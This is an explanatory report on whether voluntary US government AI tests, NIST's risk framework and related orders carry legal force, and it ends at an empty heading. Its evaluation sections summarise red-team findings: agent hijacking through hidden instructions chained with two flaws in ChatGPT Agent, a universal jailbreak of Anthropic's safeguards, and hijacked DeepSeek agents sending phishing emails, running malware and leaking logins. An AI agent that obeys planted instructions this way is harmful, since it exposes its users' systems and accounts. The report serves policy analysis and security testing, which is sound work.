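# The legal force of voluntary government AI evaluations and standards

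## Legal background: when a voluntary test or standard binds anyone

Governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union run bodies that test artificial intelligence (AI) models and write standards for them. Most of these tests and standards are voluntary, so a developer, meaning a company that builds AI models, can usually refuse a test or ignore a standard without breaking any law. But a legislature can later cite the standard in a statute, or an agency with power over the developer can act on a test result. Either step can have legal consequences for the developer. Whether this happens depends mostly on ordinary administrative law, much of it decades older than the AI industry.

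Here, an output is anything a government AI body issues other than a law or an order, such as a test result, standard, framework, guidance or recommendation. An output is binding if a court or agency can enforce it, so that ignoring it has a legal consequence.

### The bodies and their outputs

Testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, examine models and report what they find. The UK institute's American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the US Commerce Department. Officials have renamed this office twice since June 2025, so this report calls it "the US centre" throughout. Its current name comes from the Trump administration's switch to the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, which TechSpot reported in *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing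 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

NIST as a whole is a standards agency, which means it writes technical documents that anyone may adopt. A regulator, by contrast, has been given power by a legislature to make rules, investigate and punish. The US Labor Department, which enforces the federal minimum wage, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, are both regulators.

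The simplest output is a test result. For example, the US centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai released the model in June 2026. An evaluation finding is what a body reports after such a test, such as a dangerous capability or a weak safeguard. A standard sets out an agreed way of doing something. ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems, comes from an international standards organisation and not from a government, though governments take part in such work.

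NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in January 2023, is broader and looser than a standard. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2023) summarised its four functions as governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. A current example of guidance is NIST's draft on measuring "uplift", roughly the extra ability a person gains from using a model. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. A recommendation can come from a purely advisory body, such as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which could urge work like the framework but not order it. NIST describes its work on the framework as consistent with the commission's recommendations.

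### How American law ranks its instruments

Below the Constitution, four kinds of instrument matter here. They differ in whom they can bind and how easy they are to undo.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it can bind | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Anyone | Congress passes a new statute, or a court strikes it down |
| Regulation | An agency using power from Congress, after public notice | Anyone within reach of the statute behind it | The agency goes through public notice again, Congress overrides it, or a court sets it aside |
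| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies; private parties only where the Constitution or a statute allows | Any later president signs a new order |
| Guidance | An agency | As a rule, nobody | The agency withdraws it, usually without notice |

The order of the middle rows is simplified. A valid executive order also has the force of law, but its authority must come from the Constitution or a statute, and any sitting president can revoke it.

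To make a regulation under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must publish a notice of its proposal, take written comments, and consider and answer the significant ones. It then publishes the final text with a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. Lawyers call the result a legislative rule, and a company that violates it breaks the law.

Agencies can issue guidance without the notice-and-comment process that binding rules generally require. *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) divides guidance into interpretive rules, in which an agency explains how it reads the law it administers, and general statements of policy, in which it explains how it plans to use its discretion. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in an overtime pay case, *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015), is the leading modern explanation of why guidance lacks the force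 of law.

Federal law exempts some administrative employees from overtime pay. In letters of 1999 and 2001, the Labor Department said that mortgage-loan officers were not exempt. In 2006, after the department had revised its regulations and a trade association had asked for a new opinion, it said they were exempt. In 2010 it withdrew the 2006 letter and said again that they were not. It did not seek public comment on any of these opinions. The trade association sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in its favor because, under that court's precedent, an agency that had settled on one reading of a regulation could not switch to a very different one without notice and comment.

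The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that Congress had exempted interpretive rules from notice and comment, so an agency that can issue such a rule without public procedure can also change it that way. The tradeoff is that interpretive rules "do not have the force and effect of law". An employer who disregarded the 2010 opinion would lose a lawsuit only if a judge found that it had broken the statute or regulation the opinion interpreted.

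A document labeled non-binding can still have legal consequences, and in practice those consequences matter more than the label. The Congressional Research Service contrasts two papers from the Environmental Protection Agency. One told agency staff to recommend limits on mining projects in water permits. The appeals court in Washington declined to review it because it did not require companies to do anything, state authorities could ignore it, and the agency could not base an enforcement action on it. The other paper dealt with pollution monitoring and also contained standard language saying it was non-binding. The same court reviewed that paper because it required state authorities to fix gaps in monitoring through the permits they issued, and companies needed those permits.

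By that test, most outputs of NIST and the US centre rank below a regulator's guidance, because NIST has no AI regulation to interpret and no enforcement policy to announce. A finding that a model can help someone break into computer networks may be very important, but it is a statement of fact and has no status as law.

### Why an executive order reaches agencies first

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, normally to officials. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a report for Congress, explains that an order has legal effect only if the president's authority to issue it comes from the Constitution or an act of Congress. The report also quotes a 1957 House committee study, which found that such orders "usually affect private individuals only indirectly". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019), the president changes how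 officials apply the law, which in turn affects citizens.

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. Judges now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. Under that opinion, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. When Congress has been silent, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the outcome depends heavily on circumstances. A president who acts against the will of Congress has only the powers that the Constitution gives the office, minus any it gives Congress over the same matter.

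A president can therefore impose requirements on AI companies through an executive order, but only with authority from a statute. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents steer industry for national defence, to impose disclosure requirements on AI companies. Republicans and the industry saw this as overreach at the time, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to a note in the U.S. Code. He could not have revoked its terms by executive order alone if Congress had written them into a statute, as it did with several sets of sanctions on Russia.

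Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), follows the usual pattern of instructing only officials and agencies. The "Binding Operational Directives" it calls for concern the cyber defence of the government's own civilian systems. It offers developers a voluntary framework, and under one clause nothing in the section on that framework authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The order also creates no right enforceable in court against the government or anyone else, under another of its clauses.

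### What Congress told NIST to do

Congress directed in section 278h-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, enacted on 1 January 2021, that NIST "shall" advance standards and guidelines for AI and support a framework for reducing the risks of AI systems. It gave NIST's director two years to work with companies and other public bodies on a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The framework had to include common definitions of terms such as safety, robustness and explainability, case studies, and methods for assessing systems. Congress also barred NIST from using the framework to require particular technology products or services.

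NIST must therefore work on the framework, but because the framework is "voluntary", no one else has to follow it. Under the same section, NIST may fund research, assemble data sets, set up testbeds and sign contracts, including cooperative research agreements. Congress authorised money for this, rising from $64 million in fiscal year 2021 to $93.7 million in 2025. The section gives NIST no power to enter a developer's premises, demand a model, order a change or impose a fine. Because Congress chose the word "voluntary", a president who tried to make the framework compulsory for private developers by executive order would probably be in Jackson's weakest position, unless another statute supplied the power.

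The section does not mention the US centre, which gets its tasks from the Department of Commerce. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists them: helping industry develop voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading evaluations. A testing agreement gives the centre access to a model because the developer has consented. At an awards ceremony, Lutnick said of AI models that the government checks, "And we're not going to regulate it," in remarks reprinted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A later secretary could give the centre different tasks without asking Congress, but could not give it powers that Congress has withheld from the department.

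### Six routes to legal force

Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, an article for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, argues that voluntary AI frameworks are turning into de facto legal requirements. As a general claim this is too strong. Somebody with power has to attach a consequence to the document, and there are six main ways of doing so:

- A legislature can cite an output in a statute, as Texas did when it gave companies that comply with NIST's framework a safe harbour (protection from liability), and as a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026), would do for the government's own use of AI. The EU has a related device, the presumption of conformity, under which a company that follows a recognised standard counts as meeting the legal requirements it covers unless someone shows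 otherwise.
- A customer, including the government, can write an output into a contract, and the supplier then owes compliance as it owes any other contract term. President George H. W. Bush used this lever on private employers in 1992, as Richards recounts, by ordering that most federal contracts require the contractor to post a notice about union membership.
- A court can use an output as evidence of reasonable care, meaning what a careful company would have done, even where no statute mentions it. Fryc quotes decisions from 2000 and 2012 that treat industry standards and advisory guidelines this way, but both are older than NIST's AI framework, so they show what judges could do with it and not what they have done.
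- A company can promise in public to follow an output, and the FTC can then pursue a broken promise as a deceptive practice. The voluntary safety pact that Trump unveiled in September 2026 after meeting AI executives, which TechSpot reported, belongs under this heading.
- An agency with enforcement powers can act on an output that its issuer could not enforce. In 2016 the FTC linked the core functions of NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework to lapses it had alleged in its own enforcement actions, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *NIST Releases Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023).
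- Officials can press a company informally, in meetings or by telephone. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced the wide release of its model GPT-5.6 in 2026 after negotiations with the government, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, although no law required it to negotiate.

Informal pressure is the hardest of these to fit into the ranking of instruments. Courts review only final agency action, and a telephone call is unlikely to qualify. Marginal Revolution's blog post *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026) is fairly calm about the arrangement, in which the large developers keep security officials informed and release reasonably safe products because an alarming surprise would bring formal regulation. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, objects that companies get no clear standards and no path to appeal. Both sources are commentary, and they disagree more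 about whether the arrangement is acceptable than about what is happening.

The pressure can also work against oversight. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) how a few last-minute calls stopped the signing of an earlier draft of the June order, even though the draft disclaimed any mandatory authority.

### Five questions for any output

The legal effect of an output comes down to five questions:

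1. Who issued it?
2. Who had to act on it, if anyone?
3. Under what legal authority?
4. What was the penalty for ignoring it?
5. Who could undo it?

The Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division issued a 2010 opinion on loan officers under the Department's authority to administer the Fair Labor Standards Act. Nobody outside the Department had to act on the opinion itself, though lenders still owed overtime wherever the Act required it. The opinion carried no penalty of its own, and the Department could withdraw it without consulting anyone.

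## Model evaluations by the US centre

The US centre tests models that developers agree to hand over, often before release, and published models that it can download. It needs no legal power to obtain either kind, and it has none to act on any problems it finds. An American company that agreed to a test may well fix those problems, but a Chinese company that did not ask to be tested has less reason to. The results for the Chinese company's model therefore matter mainly to people deciding whether to use it.

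### The five testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to sign memoranda of understanding with the centre, in August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do together, usually without creating duties that a court would enforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, and for joint research on ways to measure and reduce risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

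On 5 May 2026 the centre, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre had also renegotiated its two older agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said that these two partnerships "reflect updated MOUs", so they are still memoranda. NIST calls the three new documents "agreements".

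The stated purpose had also changed. NIST wrote about safety research in 2024, but in 2026 it wrote about national security, "voluntary product improvements" and giving the government a clear view of international competition in AI.

The centre's access to models is the best documented part of the arrangement. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because evaluators can learn little from a refusal about whether a model could have answered a dangerous question. Experts from other agencies can take part through a task force that the centre convenes, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* adds that the company's agreement covers tests of its most advanced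 models and assessments of their safeguards.

Little is public about the agreements' terms on confidentiality and withdrawal. NIST's two announcements do not include the agreements themselves, or any terms on who may publish a result, how long the centre must keep information secret, or how a company can leave. In May 2026, NIST gave the number of evaluations but no results from them. The Commerce Department also took down a section of its website about the three new agreements that month, the AI news site Transformer reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Since the agreements are voluntary, a developer can presumably stop supplying models, perhaps after a notice period.

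### What the agreements oblige a developer to do

No published term obliges a developer to fix a flaw that the centre finds, or even to answer the report. NIST wrote of "feedback" in 2024 and "voluntary" improvements in 2026, which suggests that developers have no such duty. An unpublished clause could require a company to acknowledge a finding, but it is hard to see what penalty would enforce it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted the voluntary memorandums, which carried no penalties for violations, with SB 1047, a California AI safety bill then awaiting the governor's decision, which would have imposed them.

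The centre has also used a more formal instrument, a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets government and industry do research jointly. In February 2025 it announced a partnership under such an agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The first product came out in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It is DualChem, a benchmark, or standardised test, of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. The best got roughly 67% right, and models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous.

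A formal research agreement creates duties only between the parties that sign it. It can commit Scale to deliver a benchmark, but the developers of those 30 models have no duty to respond to their scores. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that it was up to the government to analyse the results and "ultimately make the policy decisions".

### One finding, from test to repair

The clearest public example of a finding that changed a product concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the centre's testers early access, which they used to learn how the system's parts worked together. They attacked the finished product after its release in July 2025.

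The centre found two security flaws, and at first thought them useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. The centre reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

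The centre's own account is much less detailed. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), released 13 days after OpenAI's post, is three paragraphs long. In it, NIST says that the centre worked with both companies to identify security issues, and refers readers to the companies' websites for details. It does not mention the two flaws, the success rate or the one-day repair. The detailed account therefore comes from OpenAI, whose product had the flaws and which had an obvious interest in showing how fast it responded. NIST's referral is some reason to trust that account, since the centre would have noticed a serious error in it.

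As far as the public terms show, OpenAI could lawfully have fixed the flaws months later, disputed that they mattered, kept quiet about them or ended the centre's access.

Other law would still have applied. If an attacker had used the flaws, injured customers might have sued, and the FTC could have examined any promises OpenAI had made about security. In either case, the centre's report would have been evidence against OpenAI, which could no longer have claimed that it did not know about the flaws. A voluntary finding can have the modest legal effect of putting a company on notice, even when no rule attaches to it.

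The episode was also an easy test of the voluntary system. The flaws threatened OpenAI's own customers, and the company could remove them in a day, so its interests matched the public's. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a more demanding case. Government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. Anthropic restructured the safeguards to address the underlying weakness, which was presumably a larger job than blocking that one method. Anthropic does not separate the American testers' work from that of their British colleagues, so the US centre's contribution is unclear. Neither company describes a finding that would have made it delay a profitable launch, the situation in which a purely voluntary system would be most likely to fail.

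### Testing Chinese models without an agreement

The centre can test an open-weight model without an agreement with its developer. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have released open-weight models. Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and the centre has published at least four.

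| Chinese models tested | Published | Main American models compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on almost every benchmark and much easier to misuse |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones |
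| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind, and often cheaper |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |

The September 2025 evaluation was the broadest and the most political. The centre tested seven models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other agencies. The gap between American and DeepSeek models was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

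In the security tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

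Later evaluations were drier in tone and gave more mixed results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model scored 93.1% on one set of competition mathematics problems, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but only 40.0% on a set of hacking exercises where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. In the same evaluation, the model was heavily censored in Chinese, agreeing with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points, compared with 7% in English.

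For DeepSeek V4 Pro the centre gave its headline in months. Its method comes from the statistics of school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))

The centre estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, using the results of many models on many tasks. It then converts ability into a rating like those of chess players, on which every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task where V4 has an even chance. V4's ability was closest to that of GPT-5, an American model about eight months older, which is the source of the "8 months" in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026).

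CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability as similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 also resisted hijacking far better than DeepSeek's models had in 2025. The centre chose the best of 31 publicly available attacks for each scenario, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

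### How far to trust the comparisons

Most possible criticisms of these evaluations rest on details that the centre itself discloses. For example, the first *DeepSeek* report came with a caution that its findings were preliminary and limited to the areas tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Lutnick's statement did not include this caution.

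In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the centre measured ability using versions of the American models with their system-level safeguards (filters outside the model itself) switched off, so that refusals would not lower the scores. It measured safeguards with those filters on. It added no such filters to GLM-5.2 in either case, because someone running the model on their own computers would not have them by default. Each choice suits the question it was meant to answer, but both favour the American side. A reader who combines the two results is comparing GLM-5.2 with an American product that the public cannot buy, one with full abilities and full safeguards at once. The centre also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that Z.ai's commercial service might give different results, especially on security.

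The eight-month figure for V4 depends on the mix of tests. DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with American models released two months earlier. On the centre's mathematics and science benchmarks V4 was indeed close to GPT-5.5, with 96% against 99% on one mathematics set and 90% against 96% on a set of graduate-level science questions. The lag comes mostly from other areas:

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
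|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another programming language | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 32% (estimated from part of the test) | 71% |

The centre had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them to make V4 look bad. PortBench is also private, so it is unlikely that any model saw the answers in training, but outsiders cannot check it. The centre's estimate still seems more trustworthy than DeepSeek's, because a developer can choose to report the tests on which its model does well. However, "eight months" is an average over very uneven gaps.

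Cost is the least stable of the headline results. In 2025 the centre found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini. Seven months later, DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Prices change quickly, and each comparison uses only one American model.

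The centre published the V4 cost result and the GLM-5.2 hijacking result, although both are unwelcome to anyone who wants to show that American AI dominates. This is fairly good evidence that its testers were not tailoring their findings to a desired conclusion, whatever officials said about their work.

### Buyers and government purchasing

None of the three Chinese companies had to act on these findings, and even a willing developer could not recall copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The findings can therefore have an effect only if someone else acts on them, either a buyer choosing a model or an agency with its own powers.

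NIST argued in its post *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that comparing models' security can help users understand the risks of models they might adopt. More than 400 people in the public competition made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, but attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others. Buyers can use these results to compare the models' security, but not to conclude that any of the models is safe.

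Whether the evaluations influence private buyers is unknown. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and the first evaluation, so there was substantial demand that the evaluation could have reduced. The evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking cannot have caused the model's low uptake, because the centre reported there that the model had a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek R1 had after its first month.

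Unlike other buyers, the government can turn a preference into a rule. An agency can forbid its staff to install a product. It can also write conditions into its contracts, for instance that a supplier must not use a certain model, or must show that its own model passes a certain test. A supplier that breaks a condition can lose the contract, and one that lies about compliance risks much heavier penalties under the laws against defrauding the government. Congress did something similar in December 2022, when it passed a statute ordering the video app TikTok off federal devices. Agencies then used a contract clause to extend the ban to devices that contractors use for government work.

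An evaluation by the centre could support such a rule in two ways. An agency could cite it as the reason for excluding a product, which would help if a supplier challenged the exclusion as unreasonable, or it could adopt the centre's test as a contract term. In both cases the legal force would come from the agency's power as a buyer and would reach only those who want to sell to the government, so DeepSeek would lose a customer but would not have to change its model.

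Most of the best-known restrictions on DeepSeek came too early to be based on the centre's tests. Texas, New York and Virginia barred it from state government devices in January and February 2025, seven to eight months before the centre published anything about it. Members of Congress also proposed a ban on federal devices in February. These officials were worried about Chinese access to data and about censorship.

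One important restriction came after the evaluation. The annual defence act that became law in December 2025 required the Defense Department to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems. The evaluation could have played a part, but the campaign against DeepSeek was already most of a year old by then. In October 2025, Axios quoted one reaction that the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned", which suggests that it reinforced a view more than it created one. Showing that the centre's work caused a ban would require evidence such as a rule that cites it or an official who changed course after reading it. NIST's published summaries do not recommend a ban or mention any purchasing rule based on their results.

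Such findings can also go out of date after they are written into contracts. A rule based on the 2025 results might have treated Chinese open-weight models in general as easy to hijack, but by July 2026 GLM-5.2 had withstood every public attack the centre tried. A contract term that requires a supplier to pass a current test would stay useful for longer than one that names a country or company, but it would not address worries about espionage, which do not depend on how well a model performs.

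The table sets the centre's evaluations beside a purchasing condition on the five questions asked of every output.

| Question | Test by agreement | Test of a Chinese open-weight model | Purchasing condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issued it? | The US centre | The US centre | The agency that buys |
| Who had to act? | Nobody, on the published terms | Nobody | Any supplier that accepts the contract |
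| Under what authority? | The developer's consent and NIST's research powers | NIST's research powers and the Commerce Department's instructions | Purchasing law and the contract |
| What was the penalty? | None | None | Loss of the contract, and more for false statements |
| Who could undo it? | The centre could revise the finding; either side could probably end the agreement | The centre could revise it; its superiors could block publication | The agency, unless a statute requires the condition |

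Blocking publication is a real possibility: the administration stopped the centre from releasing its model assessments in June 2026, according to Transformer.

### Candour and obligation

The companies argue that voluntary testing gives government experts deeper access to their systems than a formal inspection would. Anthropic says that it gave testers safeguards still in development, models with no safeguards, internal design documents and live scores from the filters they were trying to defeat. At critical stages, the company and the testers were in contact daily. Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that sustained work of this kind finds more than a single test before launch. This is plausible, and the ChatGPT Agent case supports it, because early access to the system helped the testers understand the product they later broke into. A company that expected a fine for every flaw might hand over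 only what the law required. However, the evidence comes from companies that volunteered for testing and selected which successes to describe.

Transformer argues that neither federal officials nor the leading AI companies are "legally obliged to listen" to the US centre's experts. It notes that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US centre with none. But the UK institute has no power to compel developers either, so the comparison is less damaging to voluntary testing than it looks. The US centre had about $15 million in funding in 2026, and the UK institute has almost six times as much, along with more than three times the staff. The shortage of American findings may therefore have more to do with the centre's funding than with its lack of legal power.

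The complaint is stronger when applied to the rest of the government. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's newest model days before the Commerce Department restricted the model's export in June 2026, and according to Transformer, the results had little influence on that decision. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, and if the department's own officials can set aside the centre's findings, developers can hardly be expected to treat them as orders.

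Another objection is that companies choose who examines them. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh write in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on tests that companies run themselves or commission from firms they choose. "Entirely" is overstated, since there had been more than 40 government evaluations by May 2026. But the centre saw unreleased models only because their developers let it, and a sixth developer could have refused without penalty. Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies.

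Each side is mostly right about a different stage of the process. Voluntary access seems to work well for finding flaws, and for fixing them when the company already wants to. It does not help when a developer disagrees with a finding, or considers the fix too expensive, and releases the model anyway. If that has happened under the five agreements, the public has no obvious way of knowing, because the published terms do not require the company or the centre to report it.

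## NIST's AI risk framework in state law and in court

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, like the US centre's tests, and NIST cannot penalise a company for ignoring it. State legislatures can, and since 2024 several have cited the framework, or national standards in general, in laws that carry penalties. The practical effect is still small. Of the four states compared here (Texas, Colorado, California and New York), only Texas has a defence in force that names a NIST text, and that defence is narrower than it is usually described. No court appears to have judged a company by the framework.

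### The framework and its generative AI profile

The framework's four functions describe a cycle of work inside an organisation. Governing means deciding who is responsible for AI risks and under what policies. Mapping means working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measuring means testing for those problems, and managing means deciding what to do about them. NIST divides the functions into 72 short statements of outcomes. One outcome under measuring is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. The framework sets no limit on how much bias is acceptable, and it allows an organisation to respond to a risk by accepting it.

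In July 2024 NIST published a companion document, the Generative AI Profile, for systems that produce text, images and similar material. It covers 12 risks, including confident false answers, easier access to information about weapons, and leaks of personal data. It suggests just over 200 actions for dealing with them.

NIST does not certify that a company follows either document. A company that wants legal credit for following one has to prove it from its own records, and a court would make the final decision.

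### Defences in Texas and Colorado

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) contains a fairly short list of prohibitions. For example, nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that intentionally encourages people to harm themselves. Health-care providers must also tell patients when they use AI in treatment. The state attorney general enforces the act, and private citizens cannot sue under it.

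A defendant escapes liability if it discovers its own violation in one of four ways:

- through feedback from a developer, a deployer (whoever puts the system into use) or anyone else who believes that a violation has occurred;
- through testing, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system misbehave;
- by following guidelines from state agencies;
- through an internal review, if the defendant "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or with another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

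The profile matters only for internal reviews. A company whose own tests revealed a violation is protected even if it has never read the profile. Following the profile perfectly gives no obvious defence to a company that first learns of a violation from the attorney general.

The defence is also poorly suited to the prohibitions. Most of them require intent, and a company usually knows what it intended without a review. The defence could still help if one team broke the law without management's knowledge, or if a clinic forgot to give patients the notice it owes them regardless of intent. The profile is about generative AI, while the act covers nearly every kind of AI system. A landlord using a tenant-scoring model would probably have to rely on "another" recognised framework, which could be NIST's main one.

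Colorado's defence was harder to use than Texas's. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) dealt with "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. A company had to show that it had discovered and cured the violation. It also had to be otherwise in compliance with either the latest version of NIST's framework and ISO 42001 together, an equivalent framework, or one the attorney general had designated. The Texas defence requires only substantial compliance, and its wording does not require the company to have cured the violation.

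The Colorado act also made the framework part of a duty. Most companies that deployed high-risk systems had to run a risk management programme that was reasonable "considering" NIST's framework, ISO 42001 or an equivalent, along with the company's size and the sensitivity of its data. A company that ignored every such framework would have struggled to comply, so following a voluntary framework came close to being an obligation.

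### A Texas penalty in numbers

Suppose a company runs clinics in Texas and uses an AI system to recommend treatments. Because of a software error, ten patients never receive the required notice. Before suing, the attorney general must notify the company in writing and give it 60 days to cure the violation. If the company cures the violation and documents the cure, the state cannot sue. But the ten patients have already been treated, and a court might well decide that a failure to give notice before treatment cannot be cured afterwards.

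The penalty for each uncurable violation is between $80,000 and $200,000. If the court counts one violation for each of the 10 patients, the company owes between $800,000 and $2 million, unless it has a defence.

| How the company discovered the error | Does it substantially comply with NIST's profile? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Yes | None |
| Internal review | No, and it follows no comparable framework | $800,000 to $2 million |
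| Its own testing | No | None |
| It did not; the attorney general told it | Yes | Probably $800,000 to $2 million |

The outcome in the last row is only probable because the company could argue that the attorney general's letter was itself "feedback" from someone who believed a violation had occurred. A court would probably reject that reading because it would give a defence to every company that received a letter.

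Other findings would change the range. If the court found the violations curable and the company had not cured them within the 60 days, the range would fall to between $100,000 and $120,000. If the court treated the software error as a single uncurable violation, the range would be $80,000 to $200,000. A continuing violation also costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day, so 30 more days could add $60,000 to $1.2 million. The act has no rule for counting violations, and in this example the count affects the penalty about as much as the framework does.

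Following the profile is therefore a kind of insurance. It is worth up to $2 million to this company if an internal review finds the error and nothing otherwise, and the company cannot know in advance whether a review will find it.

### Publication duties in California and New York

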